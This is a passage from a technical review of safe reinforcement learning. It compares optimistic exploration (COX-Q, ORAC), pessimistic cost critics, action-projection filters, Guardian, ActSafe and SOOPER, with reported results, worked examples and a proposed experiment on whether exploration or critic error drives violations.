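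For example, suppose an action has two components, forward speed and turning, with equal and independent noise. Reward increases with both, with g_r = (2, 1), while cost increases only with forward speed, with g_c = (1, 0). When λ = 0.5, the starting direction is (1.5, 1). This would move the robot faster into the hazard, so COX-Q removes the forward part and leaves (0, 1), a pure turn, which still increases reward. When λ = 3, the starting direction is (−1, 1), which reduces both cost and reward. COX-Q changes it to (−0.6, 1.2), so the robot slows down less and turns more. Cost still falls, and reward stays the same to a first approximation.

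The length of the shift depends on the remaining budget. Li and colleagues first convert the episode budget into discounted terms, so that a limit of 10 over 400 steps becomes 1.0 when γ = 0.975. Suppose the estimated cost is 0.8 and would increase by 0.05 for every standard deviation of shift. The remaining 0.2 then allows a shift of four standard deviations, even if the general maximum is six. If the estimate is already above the budget, the agent shifts only if doing so reduces cost. This calculation uses the critics' mean estimate of cost, whereas the choice of direction uses the optimistic bound.

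COX-Q also adjusts the maximum shift based on measured costs, lowering it when recent training costs are above the budget and raising it again when they are below.

COX-Q uses truncated quantile critics for learning, as opposed to exploring. It pools and sorts the quantiles that several critics predict, then discards some of the highest values for reward and some of the lowest for cost. For example, if one cost critic predicts 0, 2 and 10 and another predicts 1, 3 and 9, the mean of the pooled values is 4.2, and discarding the lowest two raises it to 6. Truncation counteracts underestimation of cost without relying on disagreement between the critics. However, Li and colleagues truncated the cost estimates only in their speed-limit experiments, so their driving and navigation results are not evidence for this part of the method.

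### Results in speed-limit and driving tasks

The speed-limit experiments, called Safe Velocity, used four simulated robots and ten training runs for each method. COX-Q soon reached high returns with test costs near zero, and learned from far less data than on-policy methods. Its training cost stayed close to the limit, especially in the middle and later parts of training, while other off-policy methods had higher training costs in at least one task. COX-Q thus used most of its cost budget for exploration, but the size of that budget is unclear because the main text of the paper gives the limit as 5 unsafe steps per episode and the appendix gives 25. One of the four tasks is a weak test of safety, since no competing method made Humanoid walk fast enough to reach the speed limit.

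The driving tests used SMARTS, a traffic simulator in which the other vehicles react to the agent. Every quarter of a second, the agent chose an acceleration and a steering rate. It earned reward for distance and a bonus of 30 for reaching its destination. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. Li and colleagues could not obtain ORAC's code, and their own implementation was unstable in this setting, so they combined ORAC's exploration with COX-Q's quantile critics. In the table, an accident is a collision or a departure from the road, and a timeout is a failure to reach the destination within 60 seconds.

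| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC variant | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Training accidents | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Overtaking | Test accidents in 2,000 runs | 193 | 100 | 103 |
| Overtaking | Test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Intersection | Training accidents | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| Intersection | Test accidents in 2,000 runs | 24 | 19 | 14 |
| Intersection | Test timeouts | 1 | 12 | 0 |
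| T-junction | Training accidents | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |
| T-junction | Test accidents in 2,000 runs | 36 | 33 | 21 |
| T-junction | Test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |

Comparing COX-Q with the ORAC variant is most informative because the two agents differ mainly in how they explore. COX-Q had about half as many training accidents as the ORAC variant in two scenarios and less than a third as many at the intersection. In overtaking, the two had almost the same number of test accidents, but the ORAC variant failed to reach its destination in 44% of runs. Among the runs that did not time out, its accident rate was 9%, compared with 5% for COX-Q. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to COX-Q's search for directions that improve both reward and cost, which keeps the agent from becoming too cautious.

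COX-Q had 7% to 52% more accidents than the pessimistic CAL in training, depending on the scenario, but over 40% fewer in the tests. Advocates of optimism propose accepting more accidents in training to have fewer afterwards, but the evidence that exploration produced this result is weak, because CAL uses different critics and the ORAC variant, which shares COX-Q's critics, also had fewer test accidents than CAL. Li and colleagues also ran CAL with one learning update per step instead of its usual 20, because they expected the higher rate to make CAL too cautious when costs are rare.

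Each driving policy comes from one training run with the same random seed, so a gap of 12 to 18 collisions, as at the intersection, could easily be chance. COX-Q has fewer collisions during training than the ORAC variant in all three scenarios, which makes that difference more credible.

None of the agents met the cost limit of 0.01 per episode, which allows one accident in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had between 7 and 52 per 1,000 in the tests. Li and colleagues chose this limit so that the agent would always be over budget and reward and cost would often conflict. They also switched off the control based on recent costs, which would have reduced the shift to zero. The driving results therefore test COX-Q's choice of direction but provide little evidence about its ability to keep to a budget.

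### Optimism about unmeasured danger

A lower bound on cost can draw an agent towards danger that it has never measured. Suppose five cost critics agree that a familiar detour has a cost of 1, but estimate the cost of an unexplored gap at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their estimates for the gap have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.4. A pessimistic bound, half a standard deviation above the mean, is 3.7. ORAC's lower bound subtracts β_C standard deviations from the mean, so its main setting of β_C = 1 gives 1.6. The driving experiments used β_C = 3, which gives −1.2, even though the cost cannot be negative. At that setting, the gap looks safer than the familiar detour only because the critics' estimates for it vary more.

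Driving into the gap would correct this error, but not in time if the gap contains a drop that destroys the robot.

McCarthy and colleagues offer some evidence, from test costs only, that optimism about cost can make the final policy safer. In PointButton1, raising β_C from 0.5 to 1 reduced the cost of the worst half of episodes from 14.3 to 9.6. They suggest that the agent had gathered more useful experience where the cost was uncertain. Raising β_C to 1.5 did not reduce the cost further (10.3).

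COX-Q lets the optimistic bound influence only the direction of the shift. The mean cost estimate limits the size of the shift, so the limit is only as accurate as that estimate. If the mean estimate rises evenly from 1 at the detour to 3 at the gap, an agent with a budget of 2.5 could go three quarters of the way to the gap. But if the true cost of the gap is 5, the true cost at that point is already 4, which is over budget.

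Li and colleagues concede that COX-Q does not control training cost effectively while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training. The adjustment based on recent costs does not depend on the critics, but like the Lagrange multiplier, it responds only after the agent has incurred the cost. They say the method's main limitation is how it measures uncertainty. Because the critics learn from pooled quantiles, their estimates may converge even for unfamiliar states, in which case disagreement between them no longer shows where the estimates are least reliable. They suggest controlling cost early in training by combining COX-Q with reachability analysis, which determines whether a state can still lead to an unsafe one, or with a learned model of the environment.

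## The view that safety should not rest on a learned critic

A fourth group of researchers would make advance knowledge of danger the main source of safety, which goes further than adding reachability analysis to COX-Q. They object that a critic, whether pessimistic or optimistic, has no examples of failure to learn from until the agent has failed.

### Why data alone cannot prevent the first failure

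Suppose the wheeled robot reaches a patch of floor unlike any it has crossed. The patch is a doormat in one building and a thin cover over a stairwell in another. The robot has collected the same data in both buildings, so any critic trained on those data gives the same estimate in both. Driving on wrecks the robot in the second building, but turning back gives up a safe route in the first. Extra critics, confidence bounds and memories of past violations don't help, because they depend on the same data. The early failures of CSC's agents are consistent with this argument.

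Even a pessimistic critic needs prior knowledge before the agent can act. If the critic starts with high cost estimates everywhere, the agent refuses anything unfamiliar. Everything is unfamiliar at the start, so the agent can't move until someone tells it which first action is safe. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) calls it unrealistic to ensure safety without any prior knowledge. That knowledge can be a model of how the robot moves, a rule that forbids certain actions, a policy already known to be safe, or a certified set of states from which the robot can always avoid harm.

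### Filters that project unsafe actions

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s². At speed v, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so it can avoid the wall only while v² is at most twice the remaining distance. The states that meet this condition form a certified set. A robot outside the set may not have hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it.

A projection filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. If the action would keep the robot inside the certified set, the filter lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest action that would:

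Φ(s, a) = the ã in A_safe(s) that minimises ½‖ã − a‖²

A_safe(s) is the set of safe actions in state s. With 2.3 m left, a speed of 2 m/s and a decision every tenth of a second, the largest safe acceleration is about 0.48. If the actor proposes 1.0, the filter outputs 0.48 instead, and on the next step it allows only full braking. The filter needs no experience of a crash, so it works from the first step of training.

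The nearest safe action is unique if the safe set is convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Real safe sets often aren't convex, so designers usually replace them with a simpler convex set that fits inside. The filter then also blocks some safe actions.

### How action aliasing weakens the gradient

A filter protects the robot but can deprive the actor of information. Suppose an action consists of a forward speed f and a turning rate t, and only forward speeds up to 0.4 are safe. The return from the executed action is

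−(f − 0.2)² − (t − 0.5)²

so the best action is (0.2, 0.5), well inside the safe set. The actor proposes (0.9, 0.2) and the filter changes it to (0.4, 0.2). It would have made the same correction to (0.6, 0.2) or (2.0, 0.2). Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing: several proposals lead to one executed action, and therefore to the same reward and the same next state.

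Designers can place the filter in either of two positions. If it is part of the environment, the critic rates the actor's proposals and has to learn the filter's effect from data. An accurate critic then gives every forward speed above 0.4 the same value, so its slope at the proposal is (0, 0.6) and the actor learns to turn more but never to slow down.

If the filter belongs to the policy, the critic rates only executed actions. Its slope at (0.4, 0.2) is (−0.4, 0.6), which correctly favours a lower speed. To reach the actor's parameters, however, this slope has to pass backwards through the filter, by the chain rule:

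∂Q/∂θ = ∂Q/∂ã · ∂ã/∂a · ∂a/∂θ

A small change in the proposed speed does not change the executed speed, so the middle term is zero for f, and the actor again receives the gradient (0, 0.6). With either placement, the actor ends up proposing (0.9, 0.5) while the robot drives at 0.4, twice the best speed. If the turning rate were also beyond a limit, the whole gradient would be zero.

The loss is certain only when the filter is in the policy, because it then follows from the filter's mathematics. When the filter is in the environment, the loss depends on the critic being accurate. A neural network critic that has learned that 0.2 is better than 0.4 may extend some of that slope past the limit, and this error moves the actor in the right direction.

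The usual remedy is a penalty on the distance between the proposed and the executed action, w‖a − ã‖². With w = 1, the penalty for proposing 0.9 is 0.25, and its slope lowers the proposed speed. If the filter is in the environment, designers subtract the penalty from the reward. If the filter is in the policy, they can add the penalty directly to the actor's loss, but the penalty's slope shrinks to zero as the proposal approaches 0.4, so the actor stops at the limit instead of continuing to 0.2. Markgraf and colleagues therefore train a second critic to predict all future penalties. This critic can push proposals into the interior of the safe set, since an action at the limit may lead to states where the filter has to intervene again.

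### Which placement works better

In theory, the best achievable return is the same for both placements. For one class of algorithms, the two placements also produce identical updates at every step of training. These algorithms sample actions from their policy and use a critic that rates states instead of actions, so the rating doesn't depend on whether the proposed or the executed action is used. The updates differ for TD3, whose actor outputs a single action for each state and whose critic rates that action.

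The final version, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), covers four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, moving a point robot to a goal behind obstacles, and controlling a battery and a heat pump. The table gives TD3's mean test return over seven training runs, where values closer to zero are better. The last two columns show the best result from the four penalty weights tried.

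| Task | Environment, no penalty | Policy, no penalty | Environment, with penalty | Policy, with either remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter clearly worked better in the environment than in the policy in three of the four tasks. Several of the runs with the filter in the policy never converged, as expected from the zero gradient. With a remedy, the policy placement had the higher mean in three tasks and was at least as good in all four according to statistical tests. The comparison somewhat favours the policy placement, because the last column shows the best of eight settings (two remedies with four weights each) and the column before it shows the best of four. Of the two remedies, the critic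 that forecasts penalties did better in balancing and energy control, and the direct loss did better in navigation, where the best safe action usually lies at the edge of the safe set.

Placing the filter in the policy also made training take between 3.5 and 12.5 times as long, because it requires differentiating through the filter. Markgraf and colleagues recommend placing the filter in the environment as a strong default, particularly where a suitable penalty weight is hard to find, and placing it in the policy where the gain justifies the computation. Their analysis does not cover soft actor-critic, on which WCSAC and ORAC build.

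### A fixed rule in Guardian

The certified sets in those experiments come from equations of motion. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a rule g(s, a) that equals 1 if an action is permitted in a state and 0 if it isn't. A learner proposes actions with no constraint on its policy, and a separate component, the guardian, replaces each forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted action. The replay buffer stores only the executed actions. Cai and colleagues argue that this avoids the conflict between reward and cost gradients that can destabilise Lagrangian training.

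The guardian also changes the critic's target. Suppose the policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the critic values them at 10, 4 and 2, and the rule forbids the first. An ordinary target would use the average over all three, 6.6, even though the agent can never take the first action. The guarded target drops that action, rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, and uses the new average, 3.2. Cai and colleagues take the rule as given and prove that repeated updates of this kind, with values stored in a lookup table, converge to the correct values for an agent that obeys it.

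On Atari games, with 100,000 steps of play per game plus a stock of recorded data, the method averaged 3.02 over 26 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. RLPD, the method it extends, averaged 2.07. Removing the guardian lowered the score in all six games of an ablation, for example from 286 to 172 in Amidar. In Breakout and Qbert, keeping the filter but dropping the guarded target scored lower than removing both, which suggests that a filter can do harm when the critic's targets are computed without it.

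Game scores provide little evidence about safety. The most direct evidence is a test on Seaquest, in which the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. Violations still occurred, so either the rule didn't cover all of them or the test ran without it. Cai and colleagues also report two scores for their method on Seaquest, 7,245 in the main comparison and 3,062 in the comparison of safety mechanisms, without explaining the difference. The meaning of the "nearest" permitted action is also unclear for joystick moves, which have no natural distance between them.

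### Expanding the safe set in ActSafe

Guardian's rule stays fixed as the agent learns. ActSafe starts with a few policies known to be safe, for example from a simulator or recorded demonstrations, and adds others as it learns how the environment responds to actions.

It does so with a model that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. Many possible versions of the environment are consistent with the data, and ActSafe is pessimistic about safety across all of them. Let P(π′) be the highest expected cost of a safe policy π′ under any plausible version. A new policy π joins the safe set if

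P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where D is an upper limit on the extra cost that the difference between the two policies' actions could cause.

ActSafe is optimistic about how much information a policy will gather. In its first stage, it ignores reward and chooses the safe policy that could pass through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. The resulting data rule out some of the plausible versions of the model, so P falls and more policies qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, a second stage looks for the policy with the highest reward in this larger safe set. As and colleagues argue that reward-seeking exploration can't replace the first stage, because the data needed to certify a better policy may lie where the reward is low.

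With high probability, this procedure provably stays within the budget throughout learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. The proof assumes normally distributed noise and smooth dynamics that a Gaussian process can represent.

The certified policy updates can be tiny. For example, an episode might have 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step, a budget of 25 and a safe policy with P = 5. If cost and dynamics change by at most one unit per unit of action, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, their formula for D allows a new policy only if its actions differ from the safe policy's by no more than about 0.0002 at each step. An agent with motor commands between −1 and +1 would need thousands of such updates to cross that range.

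As and colleagues also built a practical version for large problems, including control from camera images. On Safety Gym and a second benchmark, they report leading performance in tasks that are hard to explore, with significantly fewer violations than earlier methods. This reduction is a weaker result than the theorem's guarantee that the agent stays within the budget.

### Handing control to a known safe policy in SOOPER

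A stage that ignores reward may be acceptable in a simulator, but a robot at work would perform badly throughout that stage. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which was developed partly in response to ActSafe and explores and earns reward at the same time. SOOPER needs one safe policy, called the prior policy, which can be slow or clumsy as long as it stays within the budget.

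Before each action, SOOPER checks whether it could still afford to hand over to the prior policy afterwards. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy:

cost so far + γᵗ Q_prior(s, a) < d

Leaving discounting aside, suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4. If the estimate for the proposed action is 5, the total is 9 and the agent goes ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes control. This lets the agent go to places the prior policy would avoid, provided that the prior policy can bring it back within the budget.

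The learner trains on episodes simulated with a learned model. A simulated episode ends when the check fails, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the return that the prior policy would earn from there. If handing over to the prior policy is worth 5 and another safe route is worth 8, the learner earns more by finding that route.

SOOPER replaces ActSafe's first stage by adding an intrinsic reward proportional to the model's uncertainty at each step. Suppose a familiar route has a return of 7, while an unfamiliar one has an estimated return of 6.5 and a total uncertainty of 2. With a weight of 0.5, the unfamiliar route scores 7.5 and the agent tries it. Once the uncertainty has fallen to 0.4, the score is 6.7, and the agent goes back to the familiar route unless the new one turned out better than expected. The data also make Q_prior less pessimistic, so the check allows more actions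 and the safe set grows without a separate policy for expanding it.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the total shortfall in return over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, by a multiple of Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much can be learned about the dynamics from data. The average shortfall per episode is guaranteed to approach zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

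Both theorems require the prior policy to be safe under every model that is plausible at the start, and they fix how heavily Q_prior must penalise uncertainty. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the penalty weight is 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds about 3 to the estimated cost of each step, although the true cost of a step is at most 1. An agent that followed the theorems exactly would hand over to the prior policy almost all the time until its model was extremely accurate. The working version measures uncertainty by the disagreement among a group of neural networks, a measure the theorems don't cover.

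Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER in five simulated tasks by training prior policies, changing the dynamics and letting the agents continue to learn. SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget in all five tasks, and its return matched or beat that of every competing method that also stayed within budget. Starting from a prior policy trained in a simulator, they then trained a small physical race car, which makes 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car's reward rose to about twice that of the prior policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout.

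### When the rule or the model is wrong

Every guarantee of this kind depends on the accuracy of the knowledge it starts from. If the robot approaching the wall can brake at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 m to stop from 2 m/s, but the filter lets it get as close as 2 m at that speed. The robot hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s, even though the filter's calculations are correct.

The standard reply is to plan for the worst plausible case. A filter that assumes braking of 0.7 m/s² starts to intervene at 2.9 m and keeps this robot safe. Similarly, Markgraf and colleagues' certified sets allow for any disturbance up to a fixed size. SOOPER can start from a simulator and a limit on how far reality may differ from it, but someone still has to justify that limit. Advocates can answer that engineers can inspect and test a braking limit before the robot moves, whereas a learned critic's errors are discovered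 through accidents.

That answer is less convincing for SOOPER, because Q_prior is a learned cost critic. Unlike CSC's critic, it learns from simulated episodes, so the robot doesn't need to fail in reality first. But the working version also learns the cost function from data. If a hazard appears in neither the simulator nor the data, the method assigns it no cost, and the only remaining protection is the model's uncertainty about unfamiliar states. ActSafe's theory avoids this problem by assuming that the cost function is known.

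### When the safe set excludes the best policy

A filter that allows only certified actions keeps the robot out of the gap between the hazards unless someone has certified it. Filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration", according to As and colleagues, because they make each action safe without directing the agent towards useful data. This objection applies fully to a fixed rule such as Guardian's, although Cai and colleagues found that their learner visited more states than agents with other safety mechanisms.

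ActSafe and SOOPER expand the safe set, but expansion has limits. ActSafe adds a policy to the set only if it is close to one already there. If unsafe policies separate a better policy from the safe set, the agent could therefore fail to reach it, however much data it collects.

### When the actor relies on the filter

Because of aliasing, training does not discourage an actor from proposing unsafe actions. When the quadrotor's filter was part of the environment and there was no penalty, it intervened about 194 times per test episode. Removing the filter after training would leave a policy that had hardly ever acted without it. Guardian's learner has a similar weakness. Its actor is trained to propose actions with high estimated values, including forbidden ones, but the agent's own play provides no data on forbidden actions to correct an overestimate.

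Penalties reduce this reliance in some tasks. In the quadrotor task, interventions fell to 46 per episode and the return improved. In the energy task, they fell from 17 to zero, but the return dropped from −16.1 to −23.1. But in navigation, with the largest penalty weight, interventions rose from 84 to 97 per episode for TD3 and from 57 to 100 for A2C, an algorithm with a stochastic policy, while returns fell sharply. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the navigation task's difficulty to the conflict between safety and performance, since an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal.

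Advocates of filters can also reply that the filter can stay in place after deployment. The policy that matters is then the actor and filter together, and frequent interventions do no harm as long as the return is good. However, the filter must run fast enough on the robot's own hardware, and its model must remain correct as the brakes wear.

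## Whether exploration or the cost critic causes most violations

Work on pessimistic critics attributes violations mainly to cost estimates that are too low, while the ORAC and COX-Q papers give equal attention to how the agent gathers data. If exploration is the main cause, changing how the agent gathers data should change its training cost even when the critic stays the same. If the critic is the main cause, violations should rise and fall with its error under any exploration rule.

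Test costs also help distinguish the two causes, because researchers test the learned policy without the optimistic shift. Violations caused only by the shift should disappear in tests. If the critic underestimates cost, the agent learns an unsafe policy and should exceed its budget in tests too.

### The COX-Q ablation

Li and colleagues tested these predictions on four tasks from the speed-limit and navigation benchmarks, using three versions of their agent, all with quantile critics. The simplest version gathers data with the learned policy and its ordinary action noise. The second adds ORAC's optimistic shift, which discourages cost but doesn't cap it. The full version, COX-Q, limits the shift according to the remaining budget. The budget allowed 2.5% of steps to be unsafe in the navigation tasks. For the speed-limit tasks, the paper gives conflicting figures of 0.5% and 2.5%.

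In the speed-limit tasks, training cost depended strongly on the exploration rule, as we would expect if exploration causes most violations. Both kinds of optimistic exploration raised the cost, but COX-Q kept it below the budget. All three versions earned higher returns than the competing methods, so the critics probably account for most of the gain in return.

In navigation, the three versions performed almost identically. The gradients of reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer than 2% when the robot had to push a box, so COX-Q rarely had to correct its direction. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost, and both training and test costs exceeded the budget. Later, the error approached zero and both costs fell below the budget. Li and colleagues conclude that, where costs are sparse, underestimation is "the major bottleneck, rather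 than the exploration mechanism". They suggest replaying informative steps more often so that the critic learns about cost sooner.

A low cost estimate could cause these violations under their settings. With CAL's squared penalty, the actor's weight on cost is λ plus ten times the amount by which estimated cost exceeds the budget, or zero if that sum is negative. In navigation, λ starts at 0.001 and the discounted budget is about 1.0. If the policy's true discounted cost is 3, a correct estimate gives a weight of about 20, and the actor quickly learns to reduce cost. If the critic instead estimates 0.9, the weight is zero and the actor optimizes only reward. The low starting value of λ matters much less, because an accurate estimate above the budget raises the weight immediately.

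### Weaknesses of the navigation result

The three versions may not have explored very differently in navigation. Rare conflicts explain why COX-Q resembled the version with ORAC's shift, but not why both resembled the version without a shift. Li and colleagues point out that reward and cost are both sparse in these tasks, so most of the slopes that guide exploration are close to zero and point in highly random directions. The shift formula scales even a tiny slope up to full length, so much of the "optimistic" exploration may have been extra noise in arbitrary directions. COX-Q also shortens its shift when recent costs are over budget, as they were early in training.

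Even the simplest version explores, since it keeps soft actor-critic's action noise and takes 5,000 steps before learning begins. The ablation shows that early violations in navigation can occur without an optimistic shift, but it can't show how many come from ordinary noise. Noise during data collection can't explain all the violations, because the learned policies also exceeded the budget in tests.

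Comparing the two benchmarks is also risky because only the speed-limit critics discarded their lowest cost quantiles. The contrast could partly reflect this difference, as well as how often each task produces a cost.

The driving experiments suggest that exploration can matter even when costs are sparse. An unsafe episode there usually incurs a single cost of 10 at its end, yet changing the exploration rule made a large difference. The table compares changes to exploration with changes to the cost critic. Replacing ORAC's exploration with COX-Q's keeps the quantile critics, while replacing SAC-Lag with CAL makes the cost critic more cautious but keeps the action noise.

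| Scenario | Training accidents, ORAC's exploration → COX-Q's | Change | Training accidents, SAC-Lag → CAL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 3,215 → 1,665 | −48% | 1,570 → 1,544 | −2% |
| Intersection | 3,589 → 1,123 | −69% | 1,755 → 739 | −58% |
| T-junction | 3,837 → 1,794 | −53% | 1,965 → 1,675 | −15% |

Changing the exploration rule had the larger effect in all three scenarios, partly because ORAC's exploration is unusually bold. Even SAC-Lag had at most about half as many accidents as ORAC. CAL also adds the squared penalty, so its lower counts can't be attributed to the critic alone, and it is unclear from the paper whether its SAC-Lag baseline already had a cautious cost critic. The single training runs also limit what the table can show, as does the near-zero budget, which gives COX-Q's exploration rule more conflicts to correct.

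### Do violations rise when agents reuse old data?

The critic explanation suggests that off-policy agents should violate their limits more often, because a critic that learns from old policies' data may make larger errors. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a software library with a large safe reinforcement learning benchmark, is often cited for this claim, including by Li and colleagues, who use it as evidence that off-policy methods struggle to meet cost limits. However, *OmniSafe* evaluated on-policy agents after 10 million steps and most off-policy agents after only 1 million, so its results don't allow a fair comparison.

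Their on-policy results show that an algorithm can discard old data and still exceed its cost budget. With a budget of 25, CPO's average cost was between 29 and 49 in all eight navigation tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in six of the eight, sometimes only slightly. CPO met the same budget in speed-limit tasks such as Ant and Hopper. This difference fits Li and colleagues' view that sparse costs make a budget harder to meet, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

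Eckel and colleagues trained both kinds of agent for 10 million steps. The table gives the share of training steps that incurred a cost, averaged over three runs. TRPO-Lag and CPO are on-policy, and the other three are off-policy.

| Task | TRPO-Lag | CPO | SAC-Lag | SAC-LB | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in a circle | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
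| Hopping under a speed limit | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

SAC-Lag's cost rate was over four times TRPO-Lag's in the hopping task but nearly the same in the goal task. Differences in return also make these rates harder to compare. In the goal task, SAC-Lag's final policy had a return of 25.7 and TRPO-Lag's had a return of −1.6, so the off-policy agent learned the task with hardly any more violations. In the hopping task, both on-policy agents ended with lower returns than SAC-Lag, and a robot that moves slowly or falls early rarely reaches the speed limit.

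WCSAC tests the critic more directly, because it reuses data as SAC-Lag does but constrains the worst half of outcomes instead of the average. This cut the cost rate from 0.72 to 0.19 in the hopping task and from 0.33 to 0.18 in the circle task, but raised it from 0.06 to 0.16 in the goal task, where WCSAC's return was negative. How an agent estimates and limits cost can therefore change violations greatly under the same basic exploration method, but a more cautious constraint doesn't always reduce them.

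In other comparisons, some off-policy methods had fewer violations than on-policy ones, the reverse of the expected order. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that its off-policy method, CVPO, had far fewer violations than the on-policy baselines, although those baselines met their limits better than the off-policy baselines did. In Li and colleagues' driving tests, the on-policy method CPPO-PID had between 3,697 and 5,513 training accidents per scenario, two to three times as many as the off-policy SAC-Lag. Those runs lasted only 512,000 steps, and an on-policy agent that learns slowly spends more of a short run driving badly. Reusing old data can shorten this dangerous early phase, though it may also make the critic less accurate.

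*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) argues that learning only from a fixed dataset can lead the critic to underestimate cost, and that temporal-difference learning can make the error accumulate. An agent trained this way doesn't explore while learning, so its own exploration can't be the cause of an unsafe policy. The dataset may still lack examples of harm because of how someone else collected it. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many violations the bias causes.

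### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Two recent studies measured the critic's error directly. Li and colleagues plotted it alongside training cost in navigation, and Gao and colleagues found persistent underestimation in two on-policy methods. Even if the error and the violations change together during training, this doesn't prove that the error causes the violations. At the start of training, the actor hasn't learned to avoid hazards and the critic hasn't learned to estimate their cost, so violations and errors would both start high and fall with experience even if neither caused the other.

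Exploration also determines what the critic learns. Suppose that entering a hazard zone has a true cost of 6, the critic's estimate starts at zero, and each visit corrects a tenth of the remaining error. A robot that enters the zone five times ends with an estimate of about 2.5, while one that explores more and enters it 20 times reaches about 5.3. The second robot has four times as many violations but a much more accurate critic. Accurate critics might therefore appear to cause violations when the two robots are compared, but to prevent them when either robot is tracked over time.

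Experiments that change the critic avoid some of this confusion. MICE reduced violations by raising cost estimates near states where harm had occurred, without adding a new exploration rule. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but higher cost estimates also change where the robot goes, and therefore which data it collects. The extra cost would also act as a safety margin even if the original estimates were correct, so we can't tell from this result how many violations the bias had caused.

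### An experiment that would separate them

A cleaner experiment would replace the learned cost values with averages from simulated rollouts. For each state and action in an update, the researchers would restore the simulator to that state, take the action, follow the current policy to the end of the episode and record the discounted cost. They would repeat this many times and use the average to update the actor. Violations in these rollouts would not count as training violations, and the rollouts would not enter the replay buffer.

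The researchers would then test each kind of cost value, learned and simulated, under at least two exploration rules, such as ordinary action noise and ORAC's optimistic shift. Every run should start from the same partly trained policy and use the same fixed λ, so that neither an untrained actor nor a slow multiplier affects the comparison. If accurate values nearly eliminated violations under both rules, the critic would be the main cause. If violations persisted and still varied with the rule, exploration would be the main cause. If accurate values helped under only one rule, no single cause would explain the violations.

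Simulated averages would correct underestimation and also provide the cost of hazards the agent has never encountered. A third kind of critic could separate these effects by learning from simulated averages only for actions the agent has taken. This would remove the errors of temporal-difference learning without giving the agent information about unfamiliar hazards.

The experiment would take a lot of computation but would be possible in a small task. If the discounted cost varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 2, estimating its mean with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 rollouts. For a batch of 256 state-action pairs in the 50-step Circle2D task, that is about 5 million simulated steps per update. A run with 1,000 updates would need about 5 billion steps, which would take under an hour and a half at a million steps per second. An actor that follows the slope of Q_C would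 need more rollouts to estimate it, so a policy gradient that requires only the values of Q_C would take less computation.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) ran part of this experiment in *SB-TRPO* while developing an on-policy method that aims for zero cost. Each update must achieve at least a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available within a small policy change, and any remaining freedom is used to increase reward. One version estimates the effects of actions with learned critics. The other has no critic and adds up the rewards and costs that followed each action, so critic errors cannot build up. These sums are noisier than averages over many rollouts because each comes from a single episode.

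With β = 0.75, the version without critics was safer but earned less reward. Raising β to 0.8 in the version with critics gave the two similar safety and reward. In this method, removing the critics had about the same effect as a small increase in caution.

Violations also persisted without a critic. After 20 million training steps on two difficult goal-reaching tasks, about a third of episodes still contained at least one unsafe step, and the average was 18 unsafe steps per episode. In the hopping task, violations almost disappeared. CPO, which used learned critics, had fewer unsafe episodes in the goal-reaching tasks, but its returns were negative. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs and to noise in gradients estimated from limited samples. They measured these costs during training, so action noise may also have contributed.

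Their comparison changes the critic under a fixed exploration rule, whereas Li and colleagues' ablation changes the exploration rule and uses learned critics throughout. Neither study combines the two changes, so neither can show how much the critic's effect depends on how the agent explores.

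## What greedy and overcautious policies lose

An agent can avoid many safety violations by repeating actions it already knows to be safe, but it then misses the reward from better actions it never learns about. Test costs don't reveal this loss, because a robot that hardly moves also has a low cost.

### Why false alarms outlast false confidence

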